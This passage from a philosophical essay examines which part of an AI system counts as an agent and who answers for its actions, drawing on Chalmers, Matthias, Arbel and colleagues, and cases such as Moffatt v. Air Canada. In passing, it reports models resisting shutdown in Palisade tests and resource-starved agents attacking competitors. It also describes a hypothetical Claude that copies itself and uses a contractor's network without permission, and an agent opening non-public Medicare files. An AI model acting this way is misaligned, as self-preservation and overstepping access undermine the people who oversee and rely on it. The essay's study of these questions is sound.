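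In 2022, Brett Kagan of the Australian company Cortical Labs and colleagues reported that DishBrain, a layer of several hundred thousand human or mouse neurons growing on a grid of electrodes, had played a simple version of the video game *Pong*. The electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a regular signal after a hit and an irregular one after a miss. Within minutes, the rallies became longer on average. The company's CL1, which went on sale in 2025, combines such cells with pumps and temperature control, and Cortical Labs says it can keep them alive for up to six months.

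These cells are alive. They take in nutrients and renew their own membranes and proteins, which no chip does. People must provide the nutrients, remove the waste and keep the cells warm, but the same is partly true of a patient in intensive care. So a chip with neurons on it passes the test of doing most of its own repair, which Ana's assistant fails.

The cells' metabolism has little to do with the game, though, because they receive the same nutrients whether or not the paddle hits the ball. The researchers decided that hitting it was a success. An enactivist could therefore say that each cell has its own standard of success but that this standard doesn't apply to the paddle's movements. Kagan and colleagues proposed that neurons tend to act in ways that make their input more predictable, which would explain why they learned from the signals. If that is right, the tendency belongs to the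 cells, but the researchers connected it to the paddle. This case is a problem for anyone who thinks living material is enough for agency, because the culture's behaviour in the game is no more its own than that of a program that learns from rewards.

### Is a budget that runs out a real danger?

The OpenLife agents were supposed to be precarious, so that they would fall apart if they stopped acting, but the blog of one of them, sami, describes a milder constraint. If sami spends more than 15 dollars in a day, it stops until the budget resets at seven the next morning. When the original 600 dollars proved too little, the researchers changed the rule instead of letting the agents die.

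| System | What stops it | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Starving bacterium | It has no energy to maintain its membrane | Remains that break down |
| Neurons on a chip | Nutrients or warmth run out | Dead cells |
| OpenLife agent | The budget reaches zero | Its files and the model, ready to restart |
| Chen and Chen's agent | Health reaches zero | A saved state from which it can run again |

The survival of the files suggests that the danger is only imitated. Chen and Chen call death in their simulation irreversible, which is true within one run. But they start several runs from the same saved state, so an agent can die in one and carry on in another. The bacterium has no saved state, and although some bacteria form spores that survive for years without food, the cell has to build the spore before its supplies run out.

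The fact that the experimenters wrote the rule may not be decisive either. OpenLife's researchers decided that an agent without money would stop, whereas a bacterium without food dies whatever anyone decides. But a company can go bankrupt under rules that a legislature wrote. Its files may survive in a warehouse, yet few people would say that bankruptcy only imitates the end of a company.

The company's end is real because its parts disperse. When it can't pay its staff, they take other jobs, and finding the old files won't bring them back together. The company's sales had kept them there. An OpenLife agent's parts, by contrast, stay on the disk whether or not it sells a book, so its own activity doesn't hold them together. On this view, a person can write the rule, but the system must depend on its own activity for more than permission to run.

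An experimenter could make the loss real by deleting an agent's files when its money ran out and keeping no copies. The language model would still exist, but everything particular to sami would be gone. That would make sami mortal, but not precarious in quite the way an organism is, because another program would be destroying files that would otherwise last. The comparison with an organism would be more convincing if sami's earnings paid for its disk space and for the backups that protect its files against hardware failure. Without that income, the files would eventually be lost, just as the company loses its staff.

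*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a small step in this direction, using an agent on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. In each cycle, the system charges the agent's account, whether or not the agent authorises it, and an automatic check prevents the next cycle from running if the balance is too low. The experiments ran for 24 and 168 cycles. A researcher doesn't have to enforce the rule, but someone still has to fund the account because the agent doesn't earn any money.

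Even a real danger wouldn't give a system a norm unless it affected what the system did. OpenLife provides little evidence that the budget had this effect. The rule about money applied from the beginning, yet the agents rarely started anything until the researchers changed their instructions. After 9 May, when an allowance replaced the need to earn, the agents did less overall, but the spontaneous share of their messages stayed high. This fits the view that their apparent concern for survival came from the text describing them as alive. However, the original instructions may have suppressed an existing tendency. In an earlier simulation, Masumori and Takashi Ikegami found that language-model agents short of resources sometimes attacked competitors instead of doing their assigned task.

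A cleaner experiment would combine the two projects. Researchers could give several groups of agents the same instructions and the same information about their budgets, but vary what happened when the money ran out. Some agents would lose their files permanently, others would restart the next morning, and others would carry on as before. Given enough time to learn from what happened to others like them, the groups might begin to behave differently. If they didn't, the budget would be affecting the agents only as text in the prompt.

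Suppose an agent eventually earned enough to pay for its computing, its storage and the people who replaced its chips. It still wouldn't repair itself as a cell does, but it would be looking after itself in the ordinary sense that a person does by paying a dentist. It would be arranging energy, materials and the work of others so that it could continue, as a living coordinator does. The agent would differ mainly in that it wouldn't be alive and that any wish it had to continue would have come from the people who wrote its instructions.

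## Which part of the system would be the agent

Suppose Ana's assistant is an agent and has just emailed Maria about the new time. The agent that sent the email could be the hardware, the program, the file of weights, the running instance, the assembled system, the character the model presents, or Ana and the model together. The choice affects how many agents there are, because one file of weights can have thousands of running instances.

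In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the things we talk to "quasi-agents", because we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires, whether or not they do. This lets him ask which thing we are talking to before anyone settles whether it has a mind. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, he looks for a single system that processes what we type, produces the replies and lasts through the conversation. Its beliefs and desires should also fit together and match the ones it appears to have.

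### Hardware and programs

A data centre serves thousands of users at once, and even a single chip may process many requests together. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to move a meeting, while her colleague Paul, whose request is in the same batch, asks for help keeping it where it is. If the chip were the agent, it would be trying to do both. A person with two employers can be in a similar position, but she knows about both jobs and can decide which matters more. The chip processes the two requests separately, so nothing Paul types affects what Ana's assistant does.

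The hardware can also change during a conversation. In Chalmers's example, the service processes one message in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, so no single machine processes the whole conversation. The philosopher Derek Shiller concludes that we should first look for the organisation of a mind and then see which machines carry it out, rather than pick a machine and ask whether it has that organisation.

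The difficulty comes from sharing hardware, though, not from hardware itself. A robot vacuum cleaner has one computer that does one job in one body, so saying that the machine cleans the floor causes little confusion.

"Program" can mean the written instructions or the process of carrying them out. The instructions are the same for Ana and Paul, so they can't by themselves explain why the two requests lead to different emails. The process does differ, but then the candidate for the agent is the running instance or the assembled system.

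### A file in a drawer

Weights stored on a disk in a drawer determine how a computer would respond to any given text if it loaded them and ran the right program. In this respect they are like the structure that makes a glass fragile. A glass can be fragile for years without breaking, and being fragile isn't something the glass does.

Chalmers gives three reasons for rejecting the model as the agent. The model is a mathematical function, an abstract object that could exist even if no computer ever ran it. It doesn't change during a conversation. It also behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires explains everything it does. The disk is a physical object, so choosing it instead would avoid the first objection, but it does nothing while it lies in the drawer.

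The best reply is that Ana is still an agent when she is asleep and doing nothing, because an agent is something with the capacity to act, and she keeps that capacity. Perhaps the file has it too and only needs someone to run it. This reply defeats the simplest argument against the file being an agent, which is that it isn't doing anything now.

But a sleeper already has what she needs to act, including the brain that will do the thinking. The file needs a computer to do the calculating, a program to pick each token, and tools to send anything. The patient on a ventilator also needs a machine, but her own brain works out what to write in her memoirs. The file also doesn't respond to anything, while Ana's brain is busy all night and a loud noise will wake her. This second difference is less important and isn't decisive, since a patient under a deep anaesthetic hardly responds to anything either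 and is still an agent.

When Ana wakes up, she is still one person, with the same plans and unfinished quarrels as the night before. A thousand computers can load the same file of trained weights at once and start a thousand instances with different tasks. The instances don't remember one another, and nothing they do changes the file, even if one of them sends a rude email that Ana might have woken up ashamed of sending.

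The file would be no more like an agent even if, as a defender could imagine, a machine made a thousand copies of Ana while she slept. We might then be unsure which of them was Ana, and we might describe the sleeper as the starting point for all of them, which would make her more like the file. A paused session is a better match for a sleeping person. If the system saves the conversation and the unfinished task, the session can later resume the task, although engineers can copy it too.

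### One conversation on three machines

Chalmers's preferred answer builds on the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines run it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison with an Amazon shopping basket, which machines around the world keep track of but which really does contain the kettle the customer put in it. The post also contrasts language models with Tolkien's character Frodo. His story may move readers, but unlike a language model, he can't respond to what they say to him.

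The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks we are wrong to imagine that one individual lasts through the conversation, and he calls this a "persisting interlocutor illusion". The model runs afresh for each token, and he says that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run with the next. He considers this too little to make a lasting individual.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that the key-value cache also connects the runs, and that it carries much more than the words. In a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, the prediction made at the 101st token can draw on

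8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate links to earlier tokens, because each of the 80 layers has 8 sets of keys and values for each of the 100 earlier tokens. Each link carries 128 numbers. The quantity alone doesn't prove much, but the content is more telling. When researchers asked Claude to write a line rhyming with "grab it", it produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's internal activity already represented the word "rabbit" before it started the line, and this influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin say the representation did much of what an intention does.

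Birch could answer that a computer can rebuild the whole cache from the transcript and the weights, so the transcript and weights were the only lasting connection after all. Services often rebuild the cache when a conversation moves to another machine, because sending it across would take more resources. The new machine processes the transcript again and arrives at almost exactly the same internal states. Beckmann and Butlin allow that we could describe this either as one instance whose states are interrupted and restored or as a series of instances. The choice makes little difference to explaining Maria's email, because the new machine picks up the same task with the same information and would write nearly the same message.

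It makes more difference if the service switches models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length. The new model can't use the old cache, so it reads the transcript and builds its own. If this happened after "His hunger", the new model might plan to end the line with "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would contain two minds, one after the other. Chalmers prefers to identify the quasi-agent with the thread, a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before.

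For Lehigh University's Selfridge Lecture, Chalmers promised a comparison with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. Each worker has one body but two streams of memory, and can want different things at work and at home. Similarly, two threads can use the same model without sharing any memories.

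Congdon (2025) complains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. The complaint is reasonable if we want to know what it is like to talk to a language model, or to be one, but we should look at the mechanics to find out what sent an email.

### Two copies and one set of notes

Suppose an engineer copies Ana's assistant, including its notes about her. Ana asks one copy to find a cheaper venue for the meeting and the other to make the best case for the present one. The copies have the same weights and memories, but they immediately start to behave differently, and each may produce arguments against the other. If we explain their behaviour by their goals, we need to count two agents, whereas counting by weights would give us only one.

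But different instructions don't always mean different agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine two instances of Claude, one asked to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. Both instances might be fairly content as long as someone books a flight, or each might try to stop the other. Counting copies or prompts doesn't tell us how many agents there are unless we also know what each instance is trying to achieve.

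An assistant's notes can also outlast any one conversation. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system that keeps a "soul" file separate from its memory. The soul file sets out the agent's role, style and lasting constraints, and it stays fixed as long as that agent exists. The agent can switch to another project without losing its character or memories.

If Ana attaches all these files to a new model, the assistant still knows who Maria is and can finish the tasks it had begun, though it may plan better or refuse requests that the old model accepted. A new secretary can keep all the appointments in her predecessor's diary without becoming her predecessor. But the old secretary left with many memories that weren't in the diary, whereas the old model had no memories of Ana outside the files and the current session. So there is more reason to say that the assistant survived than to say that the secretary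 did. If the agent is the whole system, it has replaced a part, as a company does when it hires a new director. But if the agent is whatever makes the decisions, a new agent has taken over the old one's work.

The assembled system is also the best candidate for the agent that sends the email. A running instance can write the message, but it needs the surrounding program, the tools and Ana's permission to send it.

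### The character

People often name the character when they say who they have been talking to. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways to think of an AI's self: as the weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character or a system in its setting. The character may at first seem the least promising candidate for the agent, because a model can play a physician in one conversation and a Shakespearean villain in the next. When an actor plays Hamlet, we say that the actor gave the performance.

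But some characters seem to have a stable basis inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Christina Lu and colleagues, who asked three models to answer questions as each of 275 characters, from an analyst to a ghost. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity for each character. In one model, just four dimensions explained 70 per cent of the variation between these averages. In all three, the main dimension ran from characters like a teacher or librarian, who resemble the usual helpful assistant, to ones like a ghost or demon.

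Researchers have also found a pattern in a model's activity that bears more directly on goals, because it tracks the model's preference for a task. When the model behaves as its usual assistant, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords. When the model adopts an "evil" character, the pattern becomes strong for phishing. The model's preferences therefore seem to depend at least partly on the character it has adopted.

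Beckmann and Butlin therefore take two further candidates seriously. One is the part of a conversation during which the model keeps the same character. The other is all such parts taken together, across every conversation in which that model has that character. Both proposals require characters to be stable and distinct enough to tell apart, and Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for this preliminary.

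Grouping the conversations together works badly for the two copies of Ana's assistant. They could have the same friendly character while arguing about the venue, with neither knowing what the other was doing. The character would explain why both were polite but not why they disagreed. For the same reason, we don't usually say that a person's cheerfulness sent an email, even if it explains the email's tone. Limiting the character to one conversation avoids this problem, but then it is the running instance with an extra condition, which could matter if the instance suddenly turned "evil" halfway through.

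### Ana and the model together

Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, rejects Floridi's claim that language models are agents without intelligence. She argues that a model doesn't produce meaningful text alone, because a user has to find the right prompt, check the result and ask for corrections, and that takes understanding. She concludes that the agent is the collaboration between user and model. She takes this idea from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who describes collaborations in which a machine works under a person's supervision and authority. In her view, a language model is an agent only as a dependent part of such a collaboration.

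This describes much ordinary use well. Suppose Ana asks a model to draft an email, decides the draft sounds cold, asks for a warmer one and changes the last line herself. She and the model produced the email together, and she was in charge throughout.

The description is less convincing when the assistant starts at seven in the morning and writes to six people while Ana is asleep. She chose the schedule, but she isn't checking anything or correcting the wording. Van Lier could say that supervision in advance is enough, but an employer also gives instructions in advance, and we don't conclude that the employee acts only as part of a pair. Fourie's example of Mythos 5 is harder still for this view, because saying that the testers and the model together tried to trick the software maintainer would make the testers part of a deception they hadn't planned.

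A collaboration and its parts can also all be agents. When two people carry a piano upstairs that neither could carry alone, each of them still acts. So van Lier's argument shows that the model isn't independent, but we need a further reason to deny that it acts.

Van Lier doesn't rule out independent artificial agents either. She wants to reserve the word "agent" for things that can have something "up to" them, and objects that one of Floridi's definitions would make an earthquake an agent. Her difficult case is a laboratory in which AI forms hypotheses, designs experiments and uses a robot to carry them out. She leaves open whether this is autonomy, because the system does what only researchers used to do, or advanced automation, because it works within narrow limits.

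### Counting agents for the law

Arbel and colleagues want to count AI agents because the law may require identifying which one caused some harm. In their story, set in 2030, a user lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive to say that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The logs point to an instance of Claude that nobody can identify, and some of the other instances no longer exist.

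In such a case, investigators would first want to connect each action to the person or company behind it. Arbel and colleagues call this thin identity. Thick identity is more demanding because it means sorting AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need it because people can't foresee or monitor everything their systems do. If a system pursues goals, taking away its money or computing time could discourage it from causing harm, just as a fine can discourage a company. This doesn't require the system to be conscious or feel fear.

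A penalty only works if it affects the right goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what either of them does. If the other twin doesn't care about her sister, nothing deters her from behaving badly. If both are satisfied when either one succeeds, the innocent twin will willingly confess and take the punishment, so the law would have to punish both. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and one in the second, although there are two bodies in both.

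The same problem affects how developers try to make systems safe. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because a model might resist being shut down. But if the agent is a single conversation, keeping the weights doesn't preserve it. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, models that already tended to resist shutdown did so more often when they read that the computer held their only copy. Those models may have had some concern for their copies, but dramatic wording in a prompt can also change what a model writes.

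Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". People would own it, and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Whoever held its private digital key could act for it and give other systems limited permissions, such as spending up to 100 dollars. Anything done with its credentials would count legally as its own action. A public register would provide thin identity by connecting the A-corp to its owners.

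The A-corp proposal rests on the expectation that thick identity will develop without anyone having to find the agent inside the system. AI systems need money and computing time to achieve almost any goal, so a system in charge of an A-corp would share full control only with systems that had the same goals. Any others might spend the A-corp's money on something else. An A-corp that shared control carelessly would go bankrupt. Those that survived would tend to pursue coherent goals, and the law could then influence them through their property.

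The register could work even if no computer is ever an agent, just as a number plate connects a car to its owner. The prediction about coherent goals is less certain because it requires AI systems to care about the A-corp's resources and to judge each other's goals well. A badly run A-corp could also do a lot of damage before it went bankrupt. Even a successful one would be a group agent, like a company, and might contain many smaller agents or none. The law could therefore deal with the A-corp as a whole, but the proposal doesn't identify which part of it sent a particular email.

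### What each account could accept

The accounts of agency favour different candidates:

| What makes something an agent | Candidates the account could accept |
|---|---|
| Making a difference (Latour) | All of them |
| Goals that help to predict its behaviour (Dennett) | A running instance, an assembled system, perhaps a stable character |
| Adapting when its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | An instance that adapts within a session, or the weights together with their training process |
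| Representing the world, having goals and acting on them (List and Pettit) | An assembled system, or an organised group that includes people |
| Having learned from the consequences of its actions (Butlin) | A running system whose model learned in this way |
| Being answerable to others (Timaite and Castelle) | Whatever people actually hold answerable, which for now is mostly Ana or a company |
| Maintaining itself (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Ana, but none of the computing parts at present |
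| Forethought and reflection on its own aims (Margaryan) | Ana |

Only Latour's account gives us a good reason to count the file in the drawer as an agent. Dennett's requires behaviour to predict, and the file doesn't behave. Butlin's comes closest of the others, because it depends on what a network has learned and the weights preserve the results. But there the learning history is used to explain what the network does when it runs. The written program fails for the same reason as the file, and shared hardware is a poor candidate on any account that requires an agent to have one coherent set of goals. If a computer sent Maria's email in more than Latour's sense, the best candidate for the agent is the assembled system while it is running.

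## Who answers for what a computer does

Suppose Ana's assistant emails the whole office and attaches Maria's salary review by mistake. If the assembled system sent the email, we know what caused the harm, but not yet who owes Maria an explanation or whether anyone deserves blame.

Causing harm only means producing it, which a falling branch can do. Being accountable means owing other people an answer, which may involve explaining, apologising, paying or changing something. Someone is blameworthy if they have done wrong in a way that makes reproach fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* connects blame and praise with voluntary actions, such as jumping into the water to save a drowning person, or refusing to.

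People can be accountable without being blameworthy. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur whose AI software quoted some customers the wrong prices. He honoured the prices and kept testing the software to prevent further errors. It makes sense that he answered for the mistake, even if he did nothing wrong.

### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. It needs only to meet their conditions for agency and to do things that are morally good or evil. They define good and evil by a threshold on what an observer can measure. For example, a program that controls a painkiller drip, with the highest safe dose as its threshold, is good if it always stays below that dose and evil if it ever goes above it. In their view, animals and organisations can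 also be moral agents.

They call an agent "accountable" for a good or evil if it is the source, and "responsible" only if it also has the right intentions. So their "accountable" is close to what most people mean by causing something. They also suggest ways to censure a program that does evil: modify it, disconnect it from the network or delete it. But a mechanic who replaces a faulty brake isn't censuring the brake, and it is hard to see what the word "censure" adds when applied to a drip.

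Floridi and Sanders's approach is useful because it lets us say that something morally bad has happened, and find where it came from, when no person intended it. But if a moral agent is an agent that others can rightly hold responsible, the drip program isn't one. Floridi and Sanders would agree that the program isn't responsible, and much of their disagreement with their critics is about what "moral agent" means.

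The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006) took a middle position, arguing that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She thought that an action must begin with an intention to act, and that computers have no such mental states. But they aren't neutral like stones, because their designers direct them toward certain uses. If the designers of Ana's assistant made it attach any file that seemed relevant, that choice would be part of what happened to Maria, even though they had never heard of her. On Johnson's view, we should morally judge the design together with the people who made and used it. Brey (2014) similarly calls artefacts "moral factors", meaning parts of a network that have moral implications. He expects that some future robots may deliberate about morality but will still lack important features of human agents.

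### Does blame require feeling?

Other philosophers think that a moral agent must be conscious. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, argues that it seems irrational to praise or censure something that isn't conscious, however sophisticated its computations. Praise and punishment make sense as responses to beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

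Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that acting for moral reasons requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She imagines a creature that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. If it is standing on someone's foot and that person says it hurts, the creature will step off. But Véliz doubts that it does so because the person is in pain, since it has no idea what pain is. She thinks we need to feel pleasure and pain to care about what we might do to others, and that without caring we can't act for moral reasons. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally.

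Véliz's claim that people can only program an algorithm, and can't persuade it with good reasons, applies less well to current systems. If Ana tells her assistant that a third change of time would upset Maria, it may well suggest another solution. Véliz could answer that this is just one more instruction to a system that doesn't care about Maria. Her case would then depend on the system's lack of feeling rather than on its programming. She more or less accepts this when she grants that genes and culture program people too, and says that feelings help people to change course.

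Companies are a harder case for Véliz. If a toy maker knowingly sells a dangerous toy, we blame the company as well as the managers, although the company has no feelings apart from theirs. She could reply that a company contains people who can feel why the toy is bad, whereas an AI system contains nobody. On that view, we could blame companies but not computers.

List and Pettit don't mention feeling in their conditions for holding an agent responsible. Dai sets out what they require:

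- The agent faces a choice between something good and something bad, or right and wrong.
- It has the understanding and the evidence to judge the options.
- It has the control needed to choose between them.

Dai thinks a language model might meet the first two conditions but doubts that it has the necessary control, because a system can represent a moral judgement without being able to act on it. If Ana asked, her assistant might reply that salary reviews are private, and still attach one. A later system could still have moral judgements that reliably guide what it does. Whether such a system could be blameworthy depends largely on whether it is possible to understand that something is wrong without ever having felt anything.

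In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) treats being accountable as having a position in a practice where others can challenge what we say, penalise us and stop taking our word for things. This account doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. Fenoglio argues that in a conversation with a language model, only the people have that position, and that a more capable model wouldn't change this. If the assistant writes Maria an apology and she rejects it, her rejection has no consequences for the assistant. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position, so the claim is more about how people treat machines now than about what machines are.

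Like Timaite and Castelle, Véliz worries that people will blame the product instead of those behind it. Her example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Punishing the software would be just for show, and the colleges would find more students.

Her worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a machine can't be blameworthy, because blaming a machine doesn't have to reduce the blame on people. If a client pays a burglar to steal a painting, the burglar's guilt doesn't make the client any less guilty. So someone who thinks the software is a moral agent can still blame the college in full.

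### The responsibility gap

A victim may still find that no person deserves the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this will happen more and more often with machines that learn. His argument can be put in these steps:

- People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
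- The maker of a machine that learns in use can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
- Its operator often can't predict or supervise it either.
- It is bound to make mistakes, because it learns by trying things out.
- We can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
- So machines will cause harm for which nobody can justly be responsible.

Matthias contrasts this with an ordinary candle. If someone uses a candle properly and it burns down their house, they are responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Everyone knows what a candle is supposed to do. For a more complicated machine, the manufacturer gives this information in an operating manual, and so passes control to the operator. But no manual can list what a machine will do if it changes its own rules after leaving the factory.

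His examples include lifts in an office tower that learn from traffic. One of them leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. It might even have a mathematical proof that the average wait will eventually be as short as possible, but that doesn't help the executive.

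The premise about control is ambiguous, because the manufacturer didn't control whether this man would wait on this floor but did control the risk. It knew that a learning lift would sometimes make a bad choice, and it could have limited any wait to five minutes. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point. He also dismisses statistics about how often the lifts work well, because they don't guarantee that a lift won't make a mistake. But the decision to sell a machine with known risks is very important for accountability, because somebody controlled that decision. Similarly, a dog's owner may not be able to predict a particular bite but does decide whether to take the dog to a playground without a lead.

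Matthias's premise about learning fits Ana's assistant only partly, since the assistant's weights usually stay fixed while she uses it. Its makers still can't predict everything it will write, because they can't work this out from the weights and don't know what people will ask. Its notes may also change what it does later.

Matthias thinks operators often can't supervise these machines because a machine may have more information than the operator, as a car's navigation computer does, or may work too fast, like a system controlling sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) similarly worries that monitoring may not work for AI agents that operate at great speed and scale and whose decisions people can't interpret.

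Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. AI agents usually deal with other services through APIs, the fixed channels through which one program can make requests to another. A shop's server could refuse any order for more than ten pizzas, regardless of why the agent placed it. Desai and Riedl argue that such controls are in some ways stronger than the methods the law uses to discipline human agents. The controls limit the damage an agent's mistakes can do, though they don't make the agent predictable. Somebody still has to decide where to set the limits.

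The claim that we can't do without learning machines is plausible for some of Matthias's cases. One is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms, which can frighten patients and cost them money. Matthias points out that requiring an expert to check each result would defeat the program's purpose. But the programmers chose which kind of error to make more common, and they can explain that choice to a patient. The clinic can also tell patients that a positive result may be wrong.

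A machine may still do harm when everyone has taken proper care, which leaves a gap in blame. This also happens without learning machines. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. People can agree in advance who will pay for such accidents, so a victim can be compensated even when nobody is to blame. Even then, she may have nobody she can fairly resent.

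### Keeping it running

Matthias describes a machine that leaves its maker's control, but the company behind Ana's assistant keeps some control over it. The company runs the model on its own or rented computers, and it can change the standing instructions, replace the model or stop the service. So although the need for maintenance doesn't rule out a computer being an agent, it may help to show who is accountable.

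But maintaining something isn't enough to make a person answer for what it does. Suppose the patient on a ventilator tells a damaging lie about her brother in her memoirs. Her nurses keep her alive and could physically switch off the ventilator. But they don't have to answer for the lie, because they have no right to control what she writes, and she can answer for it herself.

Parents keep a small child alive too, and if the child throws a stone through a neighbour's window, the neighbour will talk to the parents. They are supposed to supervise the child, who can't yet answer for much. They are accountable because they have authority over what the child does as well as caring for the child. A company that runs an AI system is more like the parents than the nurses in this respect. Véliz says people are responsible for "the tools they create and manage", and managing a tool involves more than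 supplying it with power.

We can apply this to the people who keep Ana's assistant going:

| Who | What they can usually know or change | What they normally answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supplier | How much power the building uses | A safe and reliable supply |
| Technician | Which parts are faulty | Careful repairs |
| Company running the service | Test results, logs, permissions, updates, whether the system runs | The design, its limits and the response to known faults |
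| Ana's employer | Which files and tools the assistant can use | The access it gave |
| Ana | The task, and perhaps a draft | What she asked for and what she should have checked |

The electricity supplier isn't accountable for the email just because the email couldn't have been sent without electricity. It also couldn't have been sent without the people who mined the copper for the cables, and if every necessary contribution made someone accountable, almost everybody would be accountable for almost everything. The supplier also knows nothing about Maria and can't stop one email without cutting off the building's power.

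If the police told the electricity supplier that a building contained nothing but machines emptying people's bank accounts, and the supplier could lawfully disconnect it, the supplier would need a good explanation for refusing. It would be supplying the same electricity as before, but it would now know what the electricity was for.

A technician who replaces a failed memory chip is accountable for the repair, but not for emails later sent from the computer. If she installs the chip badly and the fault corrupts a hospital's records, she bears some responsibility for the damage. She may also have a duty to report a crime she notices in the logs.

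The company that can switch the system off has far more to answer for. If the assistant sends one private file at nine in the morning, the company may reasonably say it didn't expect this. If the company learns about the fault at ten and the assistant is still sending private files at four, that excuse no longer works. Even then, the company doesn't always have to shut everything down. A hospital may be relying on the same service, so the company might block attachments instead.

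A developer's ability to switch a system off also depends on how it distributes the system. If it publishes the trained weights and a stranger runs them on his own computer, the developer can't stop him. It is still accountable for releasing the file and for how well it tested the model. The stranger maintains the running system and decides what it may do, so he is accountable for much of the rest. Maintenance is therefore a good clue to who is accountable, because the people who maintain a system often know about it and have power over it, but it is a weak clue when they have neither knowledge nor power.

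### How the law manages without an answer

Courts have to decide who is liable for harm involving a computer, even if philosophers disagree about whether computers are agents. One approach is to treat the computer as equipment. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006), a summary of the common law that judges often consult but don't have to follow, calls computer programs "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. According to its commentary, if a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other faulty instrument. On this approach, the unpredictable machine Matthias describes is still an instrument of the person who uses it.

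A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the website said he couldn't. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

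The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and doesn't set binding precedents, but its reasoning is still useful because it didn't depend on a theory of agency. Air Canada had published false information if the chatbot was only part of its website, and would probably still be responsible if the chatbot was more like an employee, because companies usually answer for what their employees tell customers.

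Under California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. Matthias's lift manufacturer, for example, could still argue about what it should have foreseen.

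AB 316 makes an AI system's autonomy irrelevant as a defence, without denying that AI systems act autonomously. It covers those who develop, modify or use AI. It doesn't name maintenance, although someone who updates a model may well be modifying it. A technician who only replaces a chip probably isn't doing any of the three in the relevant sense, which matches the moral case fairly well.

Several American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets people and companies own property or appear in court under their own names. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also deny personhood to animals, which can act without being legal persons, so the laws don't show that AI systems aren't agents. Under these laws, though, an AI system can't be made a legal person that could own property and pay damages. A bill introduced in Ohio in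 2025 would also declare AI systems "nonsentient", which would set a legal rule without establishing whether the statement is true.

People may have to answer for what a computer does in parliament as well as in court. In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, and the case came before a parliamentary hearing in October. The agent caused the access in the ordinary sense. But a parliament that wants to prevent this from happening again needs to question people, because they can be made to explain what task the agent had, what limits applied and who was watching. The company owes an explanation because it ran the agent, whether or not anyone there was to blame. Blame depends on what they knew about the agent and what precautions they took.

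### Feeling responsible for an instruction

People are more likely to accept accountability for an outcome if they regard it as their own doing. When Ana presses a switch and the light comes on, she immediately feels that she did it. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle tested whether people have the same feeling when a computer carries out their instruction (*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, preprint, October 2026).

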